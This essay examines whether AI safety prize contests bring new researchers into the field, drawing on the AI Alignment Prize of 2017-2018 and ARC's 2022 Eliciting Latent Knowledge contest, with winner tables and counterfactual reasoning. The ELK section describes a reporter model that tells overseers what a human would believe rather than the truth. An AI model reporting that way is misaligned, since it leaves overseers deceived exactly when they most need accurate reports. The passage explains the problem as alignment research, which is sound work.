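# Who Enters AI Safety Contests, and Whether the Contests Bring New Researchers into the Field

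## What it means for a contest to recruit someone

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes the central fear that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and hurt people along the way. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities and build ways to monitor them, while others in the field work on law and policy.

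Few people work full time on AI safety. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that roughly 600 people worked full time in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical roles, compared with an estimated 400 across both in 2022. McAleese based these numbers on team pages, LinkedIn and a lot of intuition. One reader argued, based on how past estimates had been revised, that the true technical figure could be one and a half to two times as high.

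Open Philanthropy, a major funder now called Coefficient Giving, began funding AI safety work in 2015, when hardly any other donor did. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recalled that some of the early money went into finding and training people, and wrote that the field still faced "a severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck". They compared it with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking expected to commit over $1 billion that year, up from $168 million in 2024, and reported more promising projects than people to work on them. Spending meant to increase the number and skill of people working on a subject is called field-building.

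It is less clear who is in short supply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the hiring evidence, put the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, with many fellowships accepting fewer than 3% of applicants. These figures suggest that beginners are not scarce. For MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard mostly about a lack of senior researchers able to supervise juniors. Kairos, a field-building organisation, argued in 2026 that the biggest gap was in generalists. So a contest that turns a bright undergraduate into a would-be researcher probably met a more pressing need when the field had a few hundred people. Even then, beginners may not have been the main shortage. In 2019, readers of Mowshowitz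 and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, which gave the results of an early contest, were already calling mentors the scarcest resource.

Since 2017, funders and research groups have tried prize money as another way of finding people. A contest is an open call with published rules that pays only the entries judged best. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a literature review that Open Philanthropy commissioned, contrasts prizes with grants. A grant-maker must choose in advance whom to fund and pays for effort, while a prize-giver pays for a result and need not know who will produce it. This is most of the appeal for recruitment, because a contest can in principle reach an able person whom nobody in the field has heard of.

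### What a contest can do

People use the word "recruit" for at least four different effects, and a contest can have one of them without the others.

A contest can get people to try the work at all. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on making an AI model report honestly what it knows. A major purpose, according to its call for entries, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 207*, Mark Xu, a researcher at the center, had in mind someone with, say, a degree in mathematics or computer science and no real engagement with alignment, who could grasp the question in 10 to 20 hours and have a plausible answer after another 10. This effect begins before any judging, so it can reach losing entrants and people who spend a weekend on the problem but never submit, none of whom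 will appear in a list of winners. Some will learn that the work doesn't suit them, and *We Should Run More EA Contests* counts that sort of self-testing as a benefit.

Contests can also put people off. In what is called the discouragement effect, weaker contestants tend to try less, or stay away, when they expect strong rivals. One of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's readers reported feeling this by the second round.

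Employers can use a contest to collect work samples, which are pieces of real work from which they can judge whether someone would do the job well. Holden Karnofsky, in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, wrote that the Alignment Research Center's contest existed mostly to find potential research hires. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, described a similar purpose for a $20,000 essay prize in 2026, explaining that an ordinary job advertisement would bring in 1,000 résumés and no idea which applicants could do the work. Teichman's interviewees give this approach some support. They trusted the experience of having worked with someone far more than credentials, interviews or publications, and a stranger's contest entry is at least closer to that experience than a résumé is. But some of them found even a three-month fellowship too short to tell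 an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision, so a 1,000-word essay probably can't show the difference either. A contest may also identify someone who was already applying for jobs in the field, in which case it improves a hiring decision but doesn't add anyone to the pool of candidates.

Some prize money goes to people who would have done the work anyway. A commenter on *How should we run the EA Forum Prize?*, a discussion of a writing prize in the effective altruism movement, thought this was probably true of anything written for an employer or under a grant. Delaney concedes in a footnote to *AI safety prizes* that a prize will not necessarily have caused the work that wins it. Such payments recruit nobody, at least at first. Another of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's readers gave the best defence of them, expecting established researchers to win for perhaps a year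 or more, until promising people further from the field saw that the money was reliable and made the effort to compete. One could check this by looking for new names in later rounds, but Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed their prize after about a year, with entries falling, so it did not run long enough for that test.

A contest can also prompt new work without bringing in a new researcher. In the same discussion, someone with an established research agenda said that an essay setting it out would probably not have appeared without the prize, or not so soon. The essay may well have been worth the money, but the person who wrote it was already in the field.

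Prizes also give winners standing. Kudymowa and colleagues found only a weak relation between the size of a cash prize and the innovation that follows, and some evidence that prestigious medals motivate people more than cash does. A new contest in a young field has little prestige to offer. One of the Alignment Prize's organisers said more prestige was the real solution but a hard one, "unless you have a stash of it somewhere". A prestigious prize should matter most to winners who have no well-known employer or supervisor to vouch for them.

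Contest rules can't easily serve all these goals at once. Judges who reward the best work will build the prize's reputation, but the money will often go to people who already have salaries and years of practice. One commenter proposed splitting the Alignment Prize into a conventional award for prestige and a rolling one for people who couldn't otherwise get funding, with any salary or grant for the same work subtracted from the prize.

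### Insiders, newcomers and people in between

An entrant is anyone who submits at least one entry, alone or in a team. An insider is an entrant who, at the time of entry, already has a salary or a grant for work on AI safety. A newcomer is an entrant with no earlier paid, funded or published work on the subject. Many people are neither, such as someone who has published papers on alignment but works in a bank. An unaffiliated entrant has no institution behind the entry, but may still be an expert. A repeat winner is someone who wins in more than one round of a contest, or in more than one contest, and counts as at most one recruit regardless of the number of prizes.

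Whether an entrant counts as an insider, a newcomer or unaffiliated depends on how those labels are defined. Ruth, a hypothetical entrant, is in the third year of an ecology doctorate funded by a research council. She reads about alignment in her spare time for a year, then enters a contest and wins. She is not an insider, because nobody has paid her to work on AI safety. She is a newcomer because she has published nothing on it, and unaffiliated because her university had no part in the entry. With those labels, her win would be very good publicity for the contest's organiser.

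Slightly different tests would classify Ruth differently. If the organisers go by the affiliation on the entry form, she belongs to a university. If she posted two essays on an alignment forum last spring, and forum posts count as publication, she is no longer a newcomer, though she still earns nothing from the subject. If the test is whether she had an income that left her time to think, she closely resembles the professionals. Her year of Sundays also makes it harder to credit the contest with bringing her into the field, since she had started moving towards it before anyone announced a prize.

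A similar disagreement arose over the Alignment Prize. A commenter observed that, as far as they could see, every winner either worked on alignment full time or had financial support that left them time for it. One winner replied that they had done the work in their spare time, probably five to ten hours a week, alongside coursework and research on molecule design. Both could be right, since they had different tests in mind.

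### Why a list of successful winners proves little

Suppose a contest draws 200 entrants and names 10 winners, and three years later 8 of the 10 work in AI safety. An organiser could cite this in good faith in a funding application, but it is very weak evidence of recruitment. A contest's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and these figures are consistent with almost any size of effect.

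We can better judge whether a contest recruited people if we also know how many entrants were already in the field and how many of the losing entrants joined it too. The two invented contests below have the same headline result.

| | Contest A | Contest B |
|---|---|---|
| Winners in the field after three years | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Winners who were insiders at entry | 7 | 1 |
| Other winners who joined later | 1 of 3 | 7 of 9 |
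| Losing entrants who were insiders at entry | 30 | 30 |
| Other losing entrants who joined later | 53 of 160 | 8 of 160 |

In Contest A, eight winners went on to work in AI safety, but seven of them already worked in the field before they entered. One of the three winners from outside the field joined it, as did about a third of the losers from outside, so winning made no visible difference. In Contest B, 78% of the winners from outside the field joined it, compared with 5% of the losers from outside.

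B may not be the contest that recruits, even though it looks like it. Judges pick the people who wrote the best entries, and those people probably had more talent, had put in more hours, and had a better chance of a job in the field whether or not they won. The fair comparison is with entrants who were nearly as good. Suppose the ten entrants ranked 11th to 20th also included nine from outside the field, and six of those nine joined. Then seven winners joined compared with six who narrowly lost, and most of the difference between 78% and 5% comes from the judges picking people who were going to join anyway. If only one of the nine had joined, it would be reasonable to think that winning led about six people to join.

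Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it, assuming that little but luck separates them. According to Lee and Lemieux, Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced it in 1960 to study how merit awards affected later academic results, a question close to the one here. The method needs a large sample. With nine people on each side of the cutoff, one person's change of plan moves the result by eleven percentage points. Howell (2020), in *Reducing information frictions in venture capital*, could apply the method to start-up competitions because she had data from 87 of them. A single contest with ten prizes is too small, though a long series with consistent scoring might be enough.

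Even a perfect comparison at the cutoff would measure only the effect of winning. Fifty-four of Contest A's entrants, all but one of whom had lost, moved into the field within three years, compared with fifteen of Contest B's. The contest may have prompted them to move, or they may have already been planning to work in AI safety and entered as practice. Comparing winners with losers can't settle this, since both groups entered. That would require comparing entrants with similar people who never heard of the contest. A funder could arrange this by, for example, sending the announcement to a random half of a mailing list and following both halves.

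Teichman's interviewees said that a lack of supervisors limits the number of posts. If they are right, an organisation with room for one junior hires the contest winner and turns down somebody else. The field ends up with the same number of people, and it gains only if the winner is better than the person turned down.

This is also true of prizes in other fields. Kudymowa and colleagues found only a few studies of prizes in any field that made a convincing counterfactual comparison, and they criticized an over-reliance on historical case studies that are often misleading.

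### What organisers publish

Organisers usually publish how many entries came in, who won and how much they paid. The Alignment Research Center reported 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Open Philanthropy listed the winners of its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest by name, entry title and prize amount. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a summary on LessWrong, which hosted that contest, gives 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries for the four rounds.

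Even these simple counts need care, because the number of entries or prizes can differ from the number of people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK first round contest winners* reports 30 judged proposals from 25 people, and the later total of 197 also counts proposals. LessWrong lists four people as winners of the last round of the Alignment Prize, but Mowshowitz and Slepnev's own announcement names five, because two researchers shared one of the four prizes. Honourable mentions also make it harder to compare winners with narrow losers. The Alignment Research Center paid $1,000 for each of its 24, so some narrow losers also received money and a line for their résumés, which leaves no clean cutoff between the two groups.

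Organisers rarely publish anything about their entrants' backgrounds, the losers' scores, or what entrants did afterwards. This is partly understandable, since losing entrants may prefer privacy and tracking people for three years is tedious. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found a similar gap for fellowships, with little information on how many participants stay in the field. A survey of entrants would help a good deal, and one Alignment Prize winner suggested one in 2019. Without a survey, anyone studying whom a contest recruited has to rely on the winners' public careers and whatever entrants choose to recall. In the invented contests above, we would know almost nothing about 190 of the 200 people.

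## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2018

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds over 14 months without the backing of any organisation. We know more about it than about most similar contests because its entrants argued in public about whom it was attracting. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev, a longtime contributor to the forum LessWrong, organised it and helped with the judging. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, funded it and made the final decisions.

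### Four rounds

*Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000, to be split among one to five winners, for new ideas about alignment. Entries had to be first published online between 3 November and 31 December 2017. They could be of any length and could be technical, philosophical or strategic, but they had to be relevant to future systems smarter than humans. Teams could enter. The organisers offered feedback on early drafts and said that the judging would be subjective.

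The organisers did not set out to favour newcomers. One reader, whose job was already alignment, wondered whether to stay out because the prize might do more good by bringing in other people. The organisers told them to enter. Before the first round closed, another reader warned that amateurs would wonder what chance they had against professionals.

More than 40 entries came in. Many of the publicly posted entries look like the work of beginners. One entrant revived a blog after four years of silence to take part. Another called their entry a "soft" submission because they were still reading and learning. A third proposed raising AI agents in a simulated world and releasing only the best-behaved ones into ours. Slepnev sent one entrant after another much the same criticism, that they were building on notions such as empathy and respect without knowing how those work internally. The prize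 got people to try alignment work, but most of them still had much to learn. It also missed some people who might have done better. At least one regular LessWrong reader did not enter because they had not realized that a blog post would count.

In January 2018, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) declared the prize a success and tripled the money to $15,000. First prize went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Garrabrant's post classified the ways that optimising a proxy instead of the real goal goes wrong, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Five others, two of them with no affiliation, received $2,000 each.

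The second round ran until 1 April and drew 37 entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) again paid out $15,000, though they had promised $10,000. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter took first prize with a long technical paper on how reinforcement learners, systems that learn from rewards, can become misaligned. Garrabrant came second, and Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, won a prize too. It was the second win for both.

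The third round closed on 30 June and drew only 12 participants (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). The organisers paid $7,500 to Kosoy for an essay setting out a research agenda and $2,500 to Alexander Turner, a doctoral student, for two posts about stopping an AI from causing side effects. They suspected that two and a half months had been too short, so they kept the fourth round open until the end of the year, and they asked each participant for a single entry. That round drew ten entries, four of which won a total of $20,000, and the organisers then ended the prize.

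The prizes across all rounds total $60,000. The total in LessWrong's summary is $50,000, but the amounts it lists for each round also add up to $60,000.

The table lists every winner. FRI is the Foundational Research Institute, FHI is the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The organisers gave winners' affiliations only in the first two rounds.

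| Winner | Affiliation at the time | Subject of the winning work | Prizes, with round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | Goodhart's law; other alignment posts; agents that are part of the world they reason about | $5,000 (1), $4,000 (2), $7,500 shared with Demski (4) |
| Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI | Mathematical guarantees for learning agents; a research agenda | $2,000 (1), $2,000 (2), $7,500 (3) |
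| Alexander Turner | Doctoral student, CHAI intern in summer 2018 | Limiting an AI's side effects | $2,500 (3), $7,500 (4) |
| Tobias Baumann | FRI | Deflecting threats against an AI | $2,000 (1) |
| Caspar Oesterheld | FRI | Which decision theories different set-ups produce | $2,000 (1) |
| John Maxwell | Unaffiliated | A design for friendly AI | $2,000 (1) |
| Alex Mennen | Unaffiliated | Learning the goals of simple agents | $2,000 (1) |
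| Tom Everitt | Australian National University and DeepMind | Misalignment in reinforcement learning | $5,000 shared with Hutter (2) |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | Misalignment in reinforcement learning | $5,000 shared with Everitt (2) |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | Making sense of under-defined human values | $3,000 (2) |
| Alex Zhu | Unaffiliated | Framings of several alignment problems | $1,000 (2) |
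| Abram Demski | MIRI | Agents that are part of the world they reason about | $7,500 shared with Garrabrant (4) |
| Ryan Carey | None announced | Keeping an AI open to correction | $2,500 (4) |
| Wei Dai | None announced | Neglected problems in human-AI safety | $2,500 (4) |

Fourteen people won 17 prizes. Garrabrant and Kosoy each won in three rounds, and Turner won in two. Entries these three wrote or co-wrote earned $38,000 of the $60,000.

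The second round had four first-time winners, the third had one and the fourth had three. Some of them were already in the field, so these counts don't show that the prize was slowly drawing in outsiders, as its defenders hoped. Of the three in the last round, Demski worked at MIRI, Dai had been writing about decision theory and AI on LessWrong for years, and Carey had already published on the subject. Among all the first-time winners, Maxwell, Mennen, Zhu and Turner have the best claim to being newcomers. The first awards these four won totaled $7,500, an eighth of the prize money.

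### Why entries fell

It isn't entirely clear whether the first two totals count people or pieces of writing. In the second round the judges treated Garrabrant's four posts as one entry, so the two counts probably differ little. Either way, the drop from 37 to 12 was large enough to worry the organisers. Lack of time does not explain the drop, since the first round drew over 40 entries in two months and the fourth drew 10 in five and a half.

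Slepnev attributed the early numbers to novelty. The commenter who had felt discouraged by the second round estimated that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research tried it early on, then gave up because the winning entries looked more polished and productive than anything they could realistically produce. The commenter got this figure by subtracting the last round's entries from the first's, which assumes that everyone who left was a beginner who had lost heart. Some surely left because they had only one idea and had already submitted it. Still, other people described similar discouragement. One had come to feel that entering wasn't worth it, since the winners would mostly be people of a certain standing who would have done the work anyway, and forgot about the prize until they saw that it had ended. Researchers have run experiments on this discouragement effect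 in other kinds of contest, but the evidence for it here is limited to a few recollections.

One reader thought the organisers were giving up too early. He or she argued that as entries fall, each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning, so the number of entries should level off above zero. The odds did improve, from roughly one in seven in each of the first two rounds to one in six in the third and four in ten in the fourth. But people couldn't have known the odds when deciding whether to enter, because the organisers announced the totals afterwards. Slepnev expected entries to keep falling, because he thought people entered more for prestige than for money, and a prize with fewer entries carries less prestige. Four rounds are too few to settle the question, but there is no sign in the entry counts that the decline was about to reverse.

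Slepnev said he had suggested cancelling the prize mainly because he had no good ideas for making it grow and didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing. He doubted that anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. Offering ten times as much might bring the number of entries back up, but he thought it would mostly attract bad ones. A reader replied that larger sums hadn't been given a fair trial, and proposed paying for each good advance as it came in, with enough money in total that a productive researcher could live on the prizes.

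Some people were sorry that the prize ended. One had not finished an entry by the fourth deadline and had planned to enter the next round. Another was early in a doctorate and had hoped the prize would push them to write things up once they had more to say. A contest that closes after 14 months will miss people like these, which counts a little against the organisers' timing. Mowshowitz promised to publish the lessons of the prize within a month and invited people to pester him if he didn't. Several did, and one of them later looked through his posts and could not find the write-up.

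### Who had the time to enter

In an exchange under the final announcement, a commenter who worked on LessWrong itself doubted that any winner had a full-time occupation other than alignment. The commenter had not entered because they had a job and expected to need about a month of work to produce something that could win. They suggested smaller payments for good attempts that failed.

Turner, one of the winners, replied that he had fitted the work around his coursework and his research on molecule design. His idea, whitelisting, would let an AI change its surroundings only in ways that appear on an approved list. He thought about it on walks, in the shower and in dull classes. He had no research funding during the school year and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant.

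This is a real counterexample, but it doesn't show that the prize was a good way to reach busy people. Before entering, Turner had developed the core of whitelisting for an internship application and extended it as the final project for a statistics course. For his second winning post, he spent about 13 hours on one problem, several of them on a flight. Even when nobody is paying for the research, a doctoral student has a freedom to spend time this way that an employee with a family usually lacks.

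Turner's reply led Slepnev to think that money would do more good by getting people into the field than by rewarding the best work, and that a competition was probably the wrong way to recruit them. He had started in much the same way as Turner, thinking about alignment for fun in his spare time. He wrote that beginners "need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and suggested something like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

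The idea is sensible, but Turner's story is an odd basis for it. He warned that his experience might not be typical. A selective internship at CHAI drew him into serious work, and applying for it, which required a research proposal, was about as one-shot as entering a contest. But the internship offered a summer with a supervisor rather than the cheque and some attention that came with winning the Alignment Prize.

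Several readers suggested ways for the prize to reward mentoring. One proposed a smaller award for anyone who had substantially helped a winning newcomer. Another wanted a flat prize of a few thousand dollars that a person could win only once, after which they could earn a share of the prizes won by people they mentored. The objection was that most people able to mentor were already doing so, and that paying them to do more would take time away from research. But at least one commenter, evidently Kosoy, had about four hours a week to spare for new researchers and did not know how to tell them. Others urged her to post an offer, which may well have been worth more than second prize to someone trying to enter the field.

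### Paying for work already under way

The award to Everitt and Hutter started an argument about what the prize money was for. A reader of the second-round results could not see the point of rewarding their 67-page paper, which had obviously been in progress for some time and happened to come out during the contest. If the prize was meant to prompt work that would not otherwise exist, the $5,000 looked wasted.

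The reply evidently came from Christiano, since the writer described the unspent prize money as their own. His long-term goal was a world in which people who do good alignment work have plenty of money. Refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway would not serve that goal, because it would leave more money with him and less with researchers. He also thought such a rule would create bad incentives, because every winner would need a plausible story about how they would not have done the work without the prize, and the truth would become very hard to find out. He already wished there were less social pressure of this kind.

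Garrabrant volunteered in his first entry that an older version of the post existed, and linked to it so that the judges could count only what was new. This honesty could have cost him the prize under a rule that paid only for additional work, and a less scrupulous entrant would have kept quiet about the older version.

Others agreed with Christiano for different reasons. One argued that if the prize was meant to raise the standing of safety research, people had to trust the judges to choose the most useful entries, whether or not the money had caused the work. Another thought an ideal prize would consider both usefulness and additional effort, but could not see how to reward additional effort without strange side effects. The original objector did not want a rule either, because people would game it. They wanted the judges to use their discretion, and thought a 67-page paper was far from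 borderline.

Christiano's argument seems to me the stronger one if the aim is to fund good research, but it is less persuasive if the aim is to find new researchers. It hardly matters then when Everitt and Hutter began their paper, because they were already established researchers, and the first prize, a third of that round's money, could not have recruited either of them.

The prize apparently did prompt some writing. Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law had been sitting in a drafts folder for months, about 20% written, and he said under Mowshowitz and colleagues' announcement that he probably would not have finished it without the prize. He added that it had started him writing in public and led to his later posts. His account is unusually specific, and he gave it within months of the event. One entrant in the second round had also worked with him to turn the post into a formal paper. Kosoy,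 whose third-round essay probably appeared because of the prize, was more cautious. She said that she dislikes publishing anything without substantial theorems, but that this contest seemed a suitable place for an exception. Both had some reason to speak well of a prize that had just paid them, though they made these comments voluntarily.

However, Garrabrant and Kosoy both already worked at MIRI. The prize changed what they wrote and perhaps who could read it. The organisers praised Kosoy's essay as much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic, which might bring in other people later. ALTER, a non-profit, later offered $50,000 for the best contribution to the same agenda by October 2023, and said it might offer the winner a research job. Any recruitment that followed would be an indirect result with many other causes, but this is one way that paying an insider could help.

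The best evidence that the prize motivated an outsider is a comment under the first round's results. The writer said the prize had spurred them to put real effort into alignment, for reasons they did not fully understand. They were confident that the money wasn't the reason, and even the offer of feedback wasn't much of an incentive. They guessed that it was because the prize showed them that serious researchers wanted help from "random amateur LW readers like me". The original announcement had made no impression on them, but the list of winners did, partly because they had once argued with a winner on LessWrong and come away thinking of that person as an equal.

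I find this believable, but it is somewhat at odds with the complaints from a year later, when the same sort of list that had persuaded this reader to start led others to stop. The difference may have been who was on the list. The first list included two unaffiliated people and a short blog post on a familiar idea, so a reader could imagine joining them. The top entry on the second list was a 67-page paper.

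Not everyone who meant to enter did so. During the second round, Slepnev encouraged a commenter to submit something, and the commenter promised to hurry, joking that this was the "prize working as intended". The commenter read a good deal of philosophy about how words refer to things, found it no use even as a starting point, and had nothing ready to submit. Another person considered writing more to win some of the money but did no extra work. After winning, Everitt agreed with Maxwell's earlier remark that the recognition mattered more than the money.

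### What the winners did next

Eight of the 14 winners already had posts at MIRI, FRI, FHI or the Australian National University when they first won. Several stayed with the subject. Armstrong later co-founded the company Aligned AI, Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, and Oesterheld went to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate. Their careers are almost no evidence of whether the prize brought in new researchers, because all three were working in or close to the field before the prize existed.

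Winning also did not guarantee lasting employment. Garrabrant and Demski had between them won in three of the four rounds, and their joint entry in the fourth was on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason. Six years later, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations researchers, and a worried commenter asked how the two were "going to eat". *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) reports that by August Demski had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured any funding.

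Mennen, one of the possible newcomers, traced part of his winning work to AI Summer Fellows 2017, a summer programme held before Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the prize. He may have finished the work because of the contest, but the contest did not introduce him to the problem. Maxwell and Zhu each won once, receiving $2,000 and $1,000 respectively, and it is unclear whether the prize changed the direction of either one's career.

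Turner was a student in another field who won the prize twice and became a well-known alignment researcher, but an internship application, rather than the prize, appears to have led to his first alignment research. According to *Swimming Upstream*, his account of the change, he became curious about AI safety in January 2018 and assumed that he would have to study for years before he could contribute. Then he saw that CHAI was offering a summer internship. He doubted that he could compete, but applied anyway to learn where to focus his efforts. The application required a research proposal, and he had not yet read any results in the field. He opened a survey of open problems, picked the one he found most interesting, and had the idea for whitelisting after about 20 minutes of thought. He distrusted the idea enough to write code and run experiments to try to break it, and the results supported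 it.

The harder decision was whether to leave his laboratory. Anna Salamon, of the Center for Applied Rationality, had asked him, "Why are you working on molecules, then?" He was in the second year of his doctorate, and his supervisor disagreed with him about how important AI safety was. Switching meant giving up a paid research position with no promise of money after the summer. CHAI accepted him while he was still deciding. After consulting friends and safety researchers, he found a new supervisor and switched. His account does not mention the prize.

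Turner later won the fourth round with a proposal to penalise an AI for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. He came up with the idea after starting the CHAI internship, and it became the basis of several papers. The extra $10,000 was presumably welcome to a student without research funding, and winning may have helped his reputation when few people knew his work. He has since supervised junior researchers through MATS, a research fellowship, so he now provides some of the mentoring that readers in 2019 thought was scarce. Turner describes himself on his LessWrong profile as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he still worked in 2026.

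The prize may have helped Turner, but he had already chosen the field and completed an internship at one of its institutions. CHAI (2019) reported his fourth-round win under the headline "Former CHAI Intern Wins AI Alignment Prize".

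## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest, 2022: a prize run to find staff

In January 2022, three years after he paid out the last Alignment Prize, Paul Christiano ran another contest, this time to find colleagues. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded about a year earlier, had two researchers, himself and Mark Xu, and wanted to hire one or two more within months. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, had written an appeal for entrants that described the contest as mostly a search for such hires. He also reported ARC's concern that people who might make good hires were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience the work required. Karnofsky thought that in such a young field, much of what a new researcher needed was the persistence to keep asking naive questions, although a general technical background was probably very important too.

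### The vault and the diamond

The contest was about a puzzle called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In the puzzle, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and traps. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the traps go off in a given order, and the owners pick a plan whose forecast ends with the diamond on its pedestal. But if a thief put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the forecast would still show the diamond in place. To forecast that image correctly, the predictor must have taken the screen into account. The truth is therefore somewhere in its internal state, and the owners want to extract it.

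They train another model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is there. They can only train it on cases where they already know the answer, and a reporter could get all of those right in two ways. It could translate what the predictor has worked out into plain language, or it could work out what a person watching the video would believe and report that. The answers differ only when something has fooled the people watching, which is when the owners most need the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines someone asking a model of the second kind for a superintelligent insight and being told that all problems are the fault of their outgroup.

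Entrants proposed training methods that would favour the honest reporter, and ARC tried to describe a situation in which each method would fail. Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics, proposed requiring the reporter's answers to be continuous, meaning that they should change only a little when the world changes only a little. ARC illustrated the idea with a series of thefts in which the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video and no viewer could notice. The last two thefts are nearly identical, so an honest reporter says much the same about both. A reporter that predicts human beliefs switches abruptly from saying the diamond is gone to saying it is safe, and training could penalise that jump. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a predictor that stores its picture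 of the world as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

Entrants could win money without solving the problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for any proposal that handled every counterexample already published, so that ARC had to think of a new one to break it. A proposal that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it was promising enough or if defeating it took a new idea. Entrants could ask basic questions in public and email a rough outline to find out whether it was on track.

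These rules should have discouraged beginners less than those of the Alignment Prize, whose entrants had to guess what the judges would like and how good the other entries would be. ARC set the standard for winning in advance and did not limit the number of winners, so a professional's entry did not reduce an amateur's chances. The one exception was that later entrants also had to address any new counterexample that an earlier proposal had led ARC to publish.

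### An entry as a work sample

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) spent much of their time proposing algorithms and looking for ways to break them, so writing a contest entry meant doing a small part of the job. The center's *ARC is hiring* invited applications above all from people excited about this work, with or without a research background. The hiring process ended with a day of work, on site or as a paid sample. A contest entry could represent several days of work, and ARC could read it before arranging an interview.

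An ARC employee, evidently Xu, gave a fuller version of his test while discussing how long an entry would take. He thought a technical graduate new to alignment would be a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if they came up with a decent proposal after about 10 hours of reading, 10 of resolving confusions and 10 of devising the proposal. He said someone who had already thought a lot about alignment should need 2 to 8 hours, and he expected many existing researchers to need less than an hour.

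A few people reported how long they spent. One, with a strong background in computer science, machine learning and alignment, spent perhaps five hours learning the problem and another hour producing a rough proposal. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours, some of them on walks, and his proposals would have earned $15,000 if his seat on the board hadn't made him ineligible. He had almost no formal technical education, and most technical employers would have rejected his résumé, but he passed Xu's test. This is encouraging for a contest meant to find people without credentials, but Karnofsky had also talked about AI with Christiano a great deal, an advantage few strangers would have had.

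The employee said that producing a proposal in the stated time suggested that a person might be a good alignment researcher, but that a good researcher might well fail to produce one. He didn't give reasons, but some are obvious. The report describing the problem was long and dense, reasoning about worst cases doesn't suit everybody, and someone with a job and children may not have 30 free hours. The Alignment Research Center also said that many interesting submissions didn't meet the bar for a prize, so the lack of one was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value.

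If success is evidence that an entrant would make a good researcher, failure must be evidence against it, but that evidence may be very weak. Suppose 10 out of 100 entrants would make good researchers, and 3 of those 10 produce a decent proposal, compared with 2 of the other 90. Success then raises the chance that an entrant would make a good researcher from 10% to 60%, while failure lowers it only to about 7%.

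Entrants put in their own time with no guarantee of payment. One ELK report co-author, who did not work at ARC, estimated that starting from the finished report, it would have taken about 10 hours to read it and ask questions, and another 10 to turn an idea into an algorithm with a counterexample, for a roughly even chance of $5,000. That is an expected $2,500 for 20 hours, or $125 an hour, and the possibility of a larger prize raised the expected rate further.

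That was too optimistic for the average entrant. ARC's total spending averaged about $1,390 per proposal, or $70 an hour for someone who spent 20 hours and $46 for someone who spent the yardstick's maximum of 30. People who gave up before submitting got nothing. The co-author admitted to an unfair advantage from having talked to Christiano a lot over the previous year.

ARC could learn only a limited amount from an entry. The yardstick depends on hours, and ARC could not check how many hours anybody had spent. Joint entries also make it hard to tell who did what. For example, Victoria Krakovna entered *ELK contest submission* with Varma and Kumar, and Rohin Shah advised all three.

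The judges sometimes misread entries. In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's results, one prize-winner argued that ARC's counterexample did not work against another proposal they had submitted. The judge replied that ARC had filed the proposal under a different heading, then admitted misremembering the proposal, then described a version that the entrant did not recognise. Several long messages later, the judge realised they had been looking at the wrong submission. By the end, the judge could see the appeal of the idea and had only a tentative counterexample to it. An employer probably learns more about how someone thinks from an hour of this kind of exchange than from the original entry, but ARC can't have had time for it with many entrants.

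### Who won

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged the proposals it had received before 14 January, and awarded $70,000. Marks received $20,000, and no later winner received more. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and an entrant known only as P received $10,000 each, and Maria Shakhova received $5,000. Hilton also shared a $5,000 award with Holly Mandel. These awards went to seven people, although ARC's announcement gives the number as eight, apparently because Hilton is listed twice.

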